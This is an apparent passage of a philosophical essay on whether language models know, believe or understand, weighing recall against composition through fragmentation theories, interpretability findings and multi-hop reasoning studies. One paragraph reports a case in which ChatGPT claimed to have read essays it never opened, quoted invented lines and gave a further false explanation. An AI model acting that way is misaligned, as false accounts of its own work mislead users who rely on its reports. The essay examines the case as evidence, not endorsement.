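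Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that these claims are not core beliefs, which people protect even when they cannot answer a challenge. But Brandom's standard requires giving way to good reasons and not to bad ones, so protecting a belief that one can't defend doesn't count as answering to reasons. The model trained to believe in baking cakes at 450°F protected its belief in this way. Friendship is not evidence about the capital of Spain, so those retractions count against the models. The sceptical arguments are a harder case, since philosophers have struggled with them for centuries, and somebody who suspends judgement after hearing one may be giving reasons too much weight.

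A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its computation matters less than one might expect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 by the school method, it gave a good justification for 95, even though it had reached 95 in another way. Similarly, a mathematician who guesses a theorem and proves it a week later is entitled to assert it, and the proof does not have to describe how the mathematician guessed it.

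The mismatch does matter when the claim is about what the speaker did. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it had read "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it gave another false explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, accordingly treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence.

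Answering for a claim also involves accepting the consequences if it is wrong. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that readers may draw further conclusions from a model's overstated claim, even though nobody will ever hold the model accountable for it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, argue that a system can assert something only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. A sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and they think nothing is good or bad for a language model.

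However, we also expect a speaker who was wrong to withdraw the claim and whatever she based on it, and this doesn't require suffering. An instance can do this within a conversation if a user shows that its source was mistaken, but the same model may repeat the mistake to someone else a minute later. The instance comes closer to Brandom's standard than the model does, unless the developers retrain the model or give it a memory that carries the correction over. *Asymmetric Communication* denies that models keep score at all, arguing that they contribute possible moves and people decide what those moves are worth.

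### Checking words against the world

Murray Shanahan's objection concerns the model's relation to the world rather than to other speakers. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) separates the bare model, which only predicts tokens, from the system around it. If we give the bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. Knowing this is not the same as knowing who first walked on the Moon. Otherwise, anyone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

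The two kinds of knowledge differ, but a system may acquire one while acquiring the other. The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, but it came to represent the board. Shanahan therefore needs the further premise that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from the world. A person who is unsure whether Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask somebody, but the bare model cannot.

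Cappelen and Dever reply that dogmatic people update badly and still have beliefs. They also report a conversation about a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 large and red and one small and blue. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When the user added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. Being told something is a way of getting evidence, so this looks like updating. Cappelen and Dever add that a system can ask for more testimony if it doubts one person's word, but this doesn't help much if everyone it asks is repeating the same rumour.

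In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about the nature of belief. The word was originally used in situations such as one where somebody wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and then speaks and acts differently. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, web access, the ability to run programs and finally a body.

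The agents of 2026 have many of these additions. If a coding agent writes that a function returns a list, then runs the function and gets an error, it can correct what it wrote. A robot with a camera can inspect the pot. By Shanahan's standard, it is much more natural to say that such systems have beliefs, though the beliefs then belong to the whole system, not to the network inside it.

The details of the connection still matter. Shanahan warns that a model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel in it. In SayCan, an early robot system, a language model proposed steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible, but the language model itself had learned only from text. A tool that returns made-up results, like the one that reported 40 chairs, does not connect an agent to the world.

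Memory also matters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents, built by Park and colleagues, that live in a simulated town called Smallville and record what they observe as English sentences in a file. A program selects the important memories, and a language model uses them to plan the next day. One agent, which had a sentence in its file about wanting to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with sentences in the file. These sentences are more like beliefs than sentences in a diary are, because they guide what the agent does next, and new observations can change its plans.

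There is little evidence so far of how such additions affect a system's cognitive status, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Stone and Stojnić doubt that retrieved documents or written reasoning help a model recognise what its user needs to know. So an agent might have beliefs about the pot without intending to inform anyone about it.

It would also be strange if switching off a system's web access removed its belief that Paris is in France. People locked in a dark room keep their beliefs about geography, most of which they never checked. The demand that a believer be able to check its beliefs is more convincing for things that change, such as how much water is in a pot.

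### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think that most of this debate starts in the wrong place. They begin with the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, and add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that intentions require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans".

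They reject the demand that a theory of understanding come first. A biologist can find frogs to study without knowing what makes something a frog, and we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her. They leave out consciousness, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing.

Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't remove the evidence against him. Similarly, they think imaginary cases such as the Chinese room cannot outweigh what we observe in chatbots. A critic has to name something that belief requires and models lack. Cappelen and Dever then deny that belief requires it, often because some people lack it too, or they reverse the argument by saying that if answering requires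 understanding, and ChatGPT answers, then it understands.

They are right that we can recognise beliefs without a theory, as dog owners do. But their argument relies heavily on our ability to recognise minds, which they put at well over 99% reliable because we hardly ever think a refrigerator has beliefs. Someone who judged 1,000 things, including five chatbots, and was wrong only about the chatbots would still be 99.5% reliable overall. Our success with people, dogs and refrigerators is therefore weak evidence that we can correctly judge a system that developers trained to write as people do.

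Stone and Stojnić describe how easily people credit AI systems with too much, a tendency named after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions. Cappelen and Dever answer that people soon saw through ELIZA, but still have the impression that current chatbots have minds after using them for much longer. That impression could persist because current chatbots do have minds or are much better imitations than ELIZA was.

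The frog comparison also works only for clear cases. People long classed whales as fish because of their appearance, and corrected the mistake only by studying whale anatomy.

The links between mental states are weaker in models than in people. A model can choose the taller of two men based on a myth about Napoleon, or define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to use it. If an argument relied on six independent links that each held 90% of the time, all six would hold only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of the time. Cappelen and Dever think that the links support one another, so 53% may be too low. But they are prepared to infer that language models feel pleasure if desire requires it. If the argument leads to that conclusion, it seems more reasonable to doubt one of the earlier steps.

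Stone and Stojnić offer another explanation of the initial observation. They imagine a doctor who points at a room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse can still follow the instruction, because the conventions of English give the words a different meaning from the one the doctor had in mind. A chatbot's sentence about Madrid can likewise be meaningful and true without any intention behind it.

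*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees about the sentence, and adds that if models have any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical relations between tokens. The comparison between training and natural selection also counts against this inference.

Stone and Stojnić's account explains how a chatbot's answer can be true, but not why so many of its answers are true. Cappelen and Dever say that this frequency would be a mystery if the chatbot knew nothing. Stored links and the features that combine them partly explain it, but we still have to decide whether having these amounts to knowing.

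### Stretching the words

Many writers avoid choosing between crediting models with a full mind and denying them any mind at all. Lin credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, and proposes asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too, so failing at larger versions of a logic puzzle doesn't show that a model cannot think. Others introduce new terms, such as Paul's "instrumental knowledge" and Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs".

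Critics can object that this changes the subject. P. F. Strawson made the same complaint about Rudolf Carnap's practice of replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones. If we ask whether a network knows something and learn that it has instrumental knowledge, we may have the answer to a different question. Talk of degrees can be just as evasive, because it can hide what is missing. A dog and a chatbot might both be called "halfway" to knowing something, although the dog falls short because it can't give reasons and the chatbot because it can't go and look.

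However, a word can sometimes be applied to new things and keep its meaning. Masley points out that only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, and that "computer" used to be a job title. People readily say that a forklift lifts a crate, because the crate still ends up off the ground. Masley's rule is that human terms mislead when they imply abilities a machine lacks, and that avoiding them also misleads if it suggests the machine lacks abilities it has.

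Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace these disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Masley's rule won't settle those disagreements, but it helps with particular uses of a word. If a pharmacist knows the right dose of a medicine, we expect her to give the same answer tomorrow, to say so if she becomes unsure, and not to change the dose because a customer calls her a friend. Saying that a chatbot knows the dose changes the meaning of "knows" to the extent that we can't expect the same of it.

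## What recall supports and what only composition supports

The pharmacist may know the right dose simply because she remembers it. Yet people often deny that a language model knows anything because, they say, it only looks up what it has stored. Set out in full, their argument is:

1. A language model only retrieves associations that training stored in its parameters.
2. Retrieving a stored association is not knowing, believing or understanding.
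3. Therefore, a language model does not know, believe or understand anything.

The first premise is false if it means that models only recall whole answers. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with California ones, the model answered a question about Dallas with "Sacramento", which no stored link from Dallas can explain. But a critic could reply that joining two associations is still association, and that language models do nothing else.

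### Thinking by association

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) defends a version of this reply, arguing that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. When you infer that the ground is wet because it rained last night, the first thought gives you a reason for the second. In an association, one thought sets off another without giving a reason for it. For example, someone who was sick after eating a certain kind of fish may feel sick whenever they smell it, even after learning that the one they ate had been poisoned.

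Gottlieb and colleagues turn this difference into a test. We can weaken an association by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other (extinction) or by attaching a reward or punishment (counterconditioning), but not by giving reasons. If only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a step in someone's thinking, the step is probably an association. They classify further training on text as extinction. A model that had read only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together. They classify training on human ratings as counterconditioning, since low scores make a model less likely to do things like call a question stupid. They find chatting with a model harder to classify, but deny that it changes the model's thinking by giving it reasons.

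Recall explains conversation least well. In the conversation that Cappelen and Dever report, ChatGPT stopped expecting a red marble once the user said that the marble was small. The remark had this effect only because the user had said earlier that the one small marble in the bag was blue, and reasons normally depend on other information in this way. One could still call the remark a new cue that set off a different association, but that description leaves out the dependence.

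The test also measures how we can change a system, not how the system works. The modular addition network adds by a general rule, but the only way to teach it different answers is to train it further, so the test classes its sums as associations. A test that can't distinguish this network from a table of stored sums is poor evidence that language models have no general rules.

Gottlieb and colleagues count association as a kind of thinking, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that language models have no minds. The sceptic still needs the second premise, which makes a separate claim about each of three concepts.

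### Why the second premise needs splitting

The second premise is false when applied to human knowledge, because people can know something by recall alone. Most people in Britain know that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and when asked for the date they simply remember it. They know their own date of birth in the same way.

The premise is probably appealing because things like tree rings hold information but know nothing. These examples show that storing information is not enough for knowledge, but they do not show that someone who retrieves a stored fact fails to know it.

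Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, hold that carrying information is not enough for belief either, because a belief is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, there is something wrong with believing that you are, but not with imagining it. They argue that training on text alone sets a different standard, by which a model's internal states are good if they help to predict the text, whether or not they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard, and the states can then be beliefs.

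Training on text alone might do this too, if it gives internal states functions in the way natural selection does. If it does not, a model trained only to predict text would have no beliefs by this standard, even when it composed its answers. Either way, the condition does not favour composition over recall, because a model rewarded for truth could have beliefs even when it merely recalled its answers.

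The second premise is much more plausible for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz cite Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections", and a child can recite all fifty state capitals without seeing any connections between them. Belief is the difficult case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* gives the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey as one of its first examples, so a belief can be as ordinary as any stored fact. But philosophers disagree about how far a state must be able to combine with others to count as a belief.

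### Beliefs that lead to other beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, compares beliefs with other mental states that store information. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical. Their minds presumably store information about grammar that lets them do this, but few could state the rules. Stich calls the states that store this information subdoxastic, meaning that they help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

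He finds two differences between them and beliefs. One is that we can normally report what we believe. If somebody asks for your mother's maiden name, the question brings to mind something you believed all along. The other is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes a rule of grammar and then learns that if the rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will conclude that he is mistaken. An ordinary speaker whose mind merely stores the rule could learn the same thing without drawing that conclusion.

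A language model can show one of these two marks of belief without the other. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could report, as easily as we report our beliefs, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. But they could not immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. For that question, the two facts were as isolated as a speaker's rules of grammar. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) adopts a definition that requires beliefs to be able to recombine with other states that carry information, so it tests whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it.

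People do not draw every inference their beliefs allow, as Stich notes, so one failed inference is weak evidence against a belief. Some philosophers use inferential integration more generally to decide which of our states are beliefs. When people say one thing and do another, these philosophers count only the state behind the words as a belief, because they think it is better integrated. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects to this use of integration, arguing that both kinds of state are integrated only imperfectly.

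It therefore seems better to ask how many inferences draw on a stored fact. If we tell the model that Showing flooded last night, will it output that the town where Hay was born has flooded? If we tell it that everyone born in Showing can claim a free bus pass, will it output that Hay can? A model that could do all this, and failed only when the question didn't name Hay, would be much more like the linguist than the ordinary speaker.

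### Thoughts made of reusable parts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thought that applies even before any inference. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. If you can think that Dallas is hot and that Oslo is cold, you can also think that Dallas is cold, though you may not believe it. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weaker one. Anyone defending a strong version would have to explain, for example, what it is to think that the number seven is cold.

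The constraint counts most strongly against a system that stores whole answers. A tourist might memorise, by sound alone, a Hungarian question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, along with the answer that it is Austin. When a Hungarian asks her the question, she replies correctly, but she isn't expressing a thought about Dallas, because she can't use any part of what she memorised to say anything else. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a similar contrast, drawn by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, between building up a sentence's meaning from known parts and looking up whole sentences as if in a dictionary.

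But Evans's constraint has little bearing on a model that fails to chain two facts, because it requires only that the model be able to have the thought, not that it be able to infer it. The models that learned about Russ and Hay could presumably represent the thought that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, since each part of it occurs in a sentence they can produce, even though they didn't arrive at it.

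Networks may also fail to recombine parts they do have. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed in 2023 to learn small invented languages. Slight changes to the rules of a language made the model fail, even by Lake and Baroni's own criteria. A test phrase might be "dax kiki fep", in which "kiki" connects the other two words and "fep" has appeared only once before, on its own. We can infer little from these failures about large language models, which easily use a name that a user has just invented in many kinds of new sentences.

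### Beliefs in fragments

People also hold beliefs that they fail to put together. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each one but never all three together. He says his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

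Lewis's beliefs contradicted one another, but the facts about Russ and Hay do not. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) gives a closer parallel. A friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power went out, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer, which didn't work either. The friend knew that computers need electricity but didn't apply that knowledge when deciding what to do.

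Standard models of belief have no room for this. They often represent what somebody believes by a single set $B$ of possible worlds, the ones that the person has not ruled out. Let $P$ be the set of worlds in which Dallas is in Texas, $Q$ the set in which Austin is the capital of Texas, and $R$ the set in which Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Someone who believes the first two facts has ruled out every world outside $P$ and every world outside $Q$, so

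$$B \subseteq P \cap Q \subseteq R.$$

On this model, anyone who believes both facts also believes that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. This no longer follows if the beliefs are split into two fragments, $B_1 \subseteq P$ and $B_2 \subseteq Q$, because the first may leave open that the capital of Texas is Houston, and the second that Dallas is in Oklahoma.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent a fragmented mind by an access table, which lists the information available to a person in each kind of situation. Jack's table, for example, has separate rows for two questions about his neighbor. When somebody asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when somebody asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

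*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) in effect fills in such a table for language models. The researchers first argued a model out of a correct answer by contradicting it, insisting and appealing to authority. They then tested whether it could still produce the fact in the same conversation, in a fresh one, after several unrelated exchanges, and with different wording. They conclude that both context and wording affect whether it does.

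A model that can recall two facts but can't chain them may believe both in separate fragments, but recalling each fact separately isn't enough to show this. A reference book with one entry for Dallas and another for Texas also supplies both facts without combining them, and nobody would say that the book has fragmented beliefs.

Human fragments, by contrast, are large. Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything that follows from it. He could have used his belief about Nassau Street to work out which way to walk to see the sunset, and Egan's friend knew what a power cut does to a fridge. So it seems reasonable to say that a model has a belief in a fragment only if the stored fact combines with at least some others, and that a fact that combines with none is more like an entry in a book.

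Elga and Rayo are also reluctant to say that someone believes whatever they can access in at least one situation. They suggest attributing a belief if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. Lewis tentatively accepted a more generous rule for knowledge, on which you know whatever any one of your compartments knows. If we used both rules, we would sometimes attribute knowledge without belief, which most philosophers reject. To avoid this, we would have to make the rule for knowledge stricter or the one for belief more generous.

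Thinkers may also fail to put facts together because of limits on how they process the information they have, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts with fragmentation. Most people need time to work out 17 × 24, but it would be odd to say that their knowledge of multiplication is in fragments. Language models seem to have both problems. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two-hop questions when it had more positions to compute in, so part of its difficulty was probably a lack of computation. The transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained looks more like a case of fragmentation, because it had the second fact but couldn't reach it from the first.

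### Four systems and one question

What we can attribute to a system depends heavily on how it reaches its answer. Suppose we ask four systems for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The first has stored "Austin" as the answer to the whole question. The second has stored that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but never combines these facts, even in writing. The third combines the two facts internally, and the fourth can combine them only after writing "Texas".

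| System | Knowledge (reliabilism) | Belief | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the whole answer | The answer, if its training usually stores truths | The answer at most, and only if it also guides other responses (interpretationism, inferential integration) | None |
| Holds both facts but cannot chain them | Both facts, but not the answer | Both facts in fragments, if each combines with some others. Not the answer | None of how the two facts are connected |
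| Chains them internally | Both facts and the answer | Both facts and the answer, on all the accounts of belief that do not require consciousness | A little, if the method also works for other cities and states |
| Chains them only in writing | Both facts, and the answer once it has worked it out | Both facts throughout. The answer belongs to the instance that has worked it out | A little, in the model together with its text |

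To attribute knowledge, we must either assume that the stored facts are also beliefs or accept a notion like Paul's instrumental knowledge, which requires only true and reliable output.

If we asked only about Dallas, we could not tell the system that stores the whole answer from the one that chains internally. This would not matter to Elga and Rayo, because an access table records only what is available, not where it came from. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers who care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the seller had it in stock or printed it on demand.

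The difference appears when we ask more questions. Suppose each system must answer 20 questions about the state containing each of 1,000 Texan towns, such as what its capital is or who its governor is. Storing every answer separately takes 20,000 links. A system that chains needs only 1,020, with 1,000 from the towns to Texas and 20 from Texas to the answers. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the chaining system could correct all 1,000 answers about the capital by changing one link, while the other system would have to change 1,000 links. Freeborn's compression test checks for this same saving, which is the reason for crediting the chaining system with a little understanding. The credit is limited because the system may be unable to explain why states have capitals.

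It is hard to find a clear real example of a system that recalls both facts but can never chain them. Gao and colleagues present their memory module as one, but it may fail to chain facts because it recalls the individual facts poorly.

Most language models fit different rows of the table for different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested 41 models on 7,232 questions. To rule out stored answers, they excluded questions whose first item appeared together with the answer in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts needed for an answer could combine them without writing out intermediate steps.

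The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. They succeeded only about 6% of the time when the bridge was a year, as in naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born. Only 166 questions had a country as the bridge, so the 80% is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Results were much better and more even when the models wrote out the steps.

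Models have improved since then, but there is no reason to expect equal improvement for every kind of bridge. The same model could believe, without writing anything, that a university's country has a certain anthem, but need to work out in writing who won the prize in a given person's birth year. The table should therefore apply to how a model handles a particular kind of question, not to the model as a whole.

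### Composed answers that are not knowledge

For knowledge, composing an answer isn't always better than recalling it. Suppose a model has stored the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When someone asks for the capital of the country with the Great Barrier Reef, the model combines this claim with the fact that the reef is in Australia and names Sydney. It has composed its answer but does not know it, because the answer is false.

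The mistake in the Sydney example is still evidence of belief, because the false claim led to a further false claim, as we would expect of a false belief. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a wrong step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil made an inference, but a bad one. They use this point against Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think because anything that thinks is mostly rational and language models would not be.

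Composed answers also carry the risk of error in each part. If a model is right about each of two facts 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it will be right about both only 81% of the time. A few pairs containing an error may still give the right answer by luck, as the myth about Napoleon's height did. If another model has stored the whole answer by a process that is right 95% of the time, a reliabilist should say that the second model has the better claim to knowledge.

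### Rules followed by rote

Composition is not enough for understanding either. A pupil learns that to find an average, you add up the numbers and divide by how many there are. She can now find the average of any list, so she isn't recalling stored answers. Then her teacher asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a village at 30 kilometres per hour and returns along the same road at 60. She answers 45. The right answer is 40, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed:

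$$\frac{2 \times 30 + 1 \times 60}{3} = 40.$$

By Freeborn's standard, she may well understand what the average of a list is, because she has a compact method that works for new lists. By Hills's standard, she understands little about why it is the average, because she can't explain the rule or tell when it stops applying. We can test whether a model is in the same position by changing the problem so that the usual rule gives the wrong answer. New examples of the usual kind won't help, because a model following the rule by rote would get them right too.

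### Remembering what one once worked out

An experienced doctor may recognise a disease from a rash without conscious reasoning. As a student she learned how the disease damages the blood vessels, but now she simply remembers what the rash looks like. We would still say that she understands the disease, whereas if recall excluded understanding, she would seem to have lost that understanding as she gained experience.

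We say that she understands the disease because of what she can still work out, not because of how she reached this diagnosis. She can go back to the mechanism and work out what to expect if the patient is already taking a drug that affects the blood vessels. If she had forgotten the mechanism completely, she might still know that the rash is a sign of the disease, but we would say that she used to understand why.

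The argument from mere retrieval fails even when the question is whether a model understands. If researchers trace one of a model's answers to a stored link, they show only that this answer is not evidence of understanding. The model may still be able to compose the answer when the stored link fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had both a stored link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas.

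Practice can also turn a composed answer into a stored one. A waiter who works out a 10% service charge every evening soon remembers that it is £4.80 on the £48 set menu. If the restaurant raises the charge to 12%, anyone who still does the sum will get £5.76. The waiter knows the new rate and can multiply, but he may go on saying £4.80 because, like Egan's friend in the power cut, he doesn't use what he knows.

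For the waiter's present belief, it therefore matters only whether the answer still depends on its parts. We can check this in a network by changing one of the parts. Suppose a model originally learned to reach Austin through Texas, and further training on the same question gave it a direct link from the question to the answer. If it now answers "Austin" even when researchers replace Texas with California, it has stored the answer, however it first arrived at it. It may still know that the answer is Austin, but it would go on giving that answer even after learning that Texas had moved its capital.

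### A difference of degree

One could object that recall and composition differ only in degree. Recall already generalises over wordings, and it also involves some combination. To recall the capital of Texas, a network has to combine "Texas" with "capital", because "Texas" alone could equally lead to the state's largest city. *Compositionality decomposed* argues that any model that can handle sequences outside its training data must have learned some parts and some way of recombining them, and that the more interesting question is whether these are the right parts and rules.

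The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose view Gottlieb and colleagues describe, also denies a sharp line between association and inference. His example is a group of lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand recognises that the situation resembles earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts this as an inference, though it rests on similarity rather than a rule.

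Researchers also treat the ability to recombine parts as a matter of degree. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) uses Hadley's (1994) distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences as long as its training data included every word in every grammatical position the word can occupy. A strongly systematic network can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. If "Ruth" appeared in training only as the person somebody sees, only a strongly systematic network could handle a sentence in which Ruth does the seeing.

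Recall and composition differ in what the network combines, though the objection is right that there is no sharp line between them. When a network recalls the capital of Texas, it combines parts of the question to find one stored fact. When it composes the answer about Dallas, it first retrieves Texas, which helps determine what it retrieves next. Researchers can test for this by replacing the intermediate result, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. The outcome could be a matter of degree. If the replacement made "Sacramento" much more probable but left "Austin" with a 30% chance, it would be natural to say that both routes contribute.

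Accepting degrees causes little trouble for knowledge, which bare recall can provide anyway, or for understanding, which Freeborn and many others already treat as a matter of degree. It causes more trouble for belief, because we usually say that somebody either believes a thing or doesn't. In borderline cases we may do better to describe what a stored fact can do. If the fact about Hay's birthplace affects a model's answers about floods and bus passes but not its answers about Russ's spouse, saying so is more informative than saying that the model does or doesn't believe it. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) makes a similar suggestion. Readers who want to reserve "belief" for more respectable states can read "information" instead, but they will still have to ask how the mind organises what it stores.
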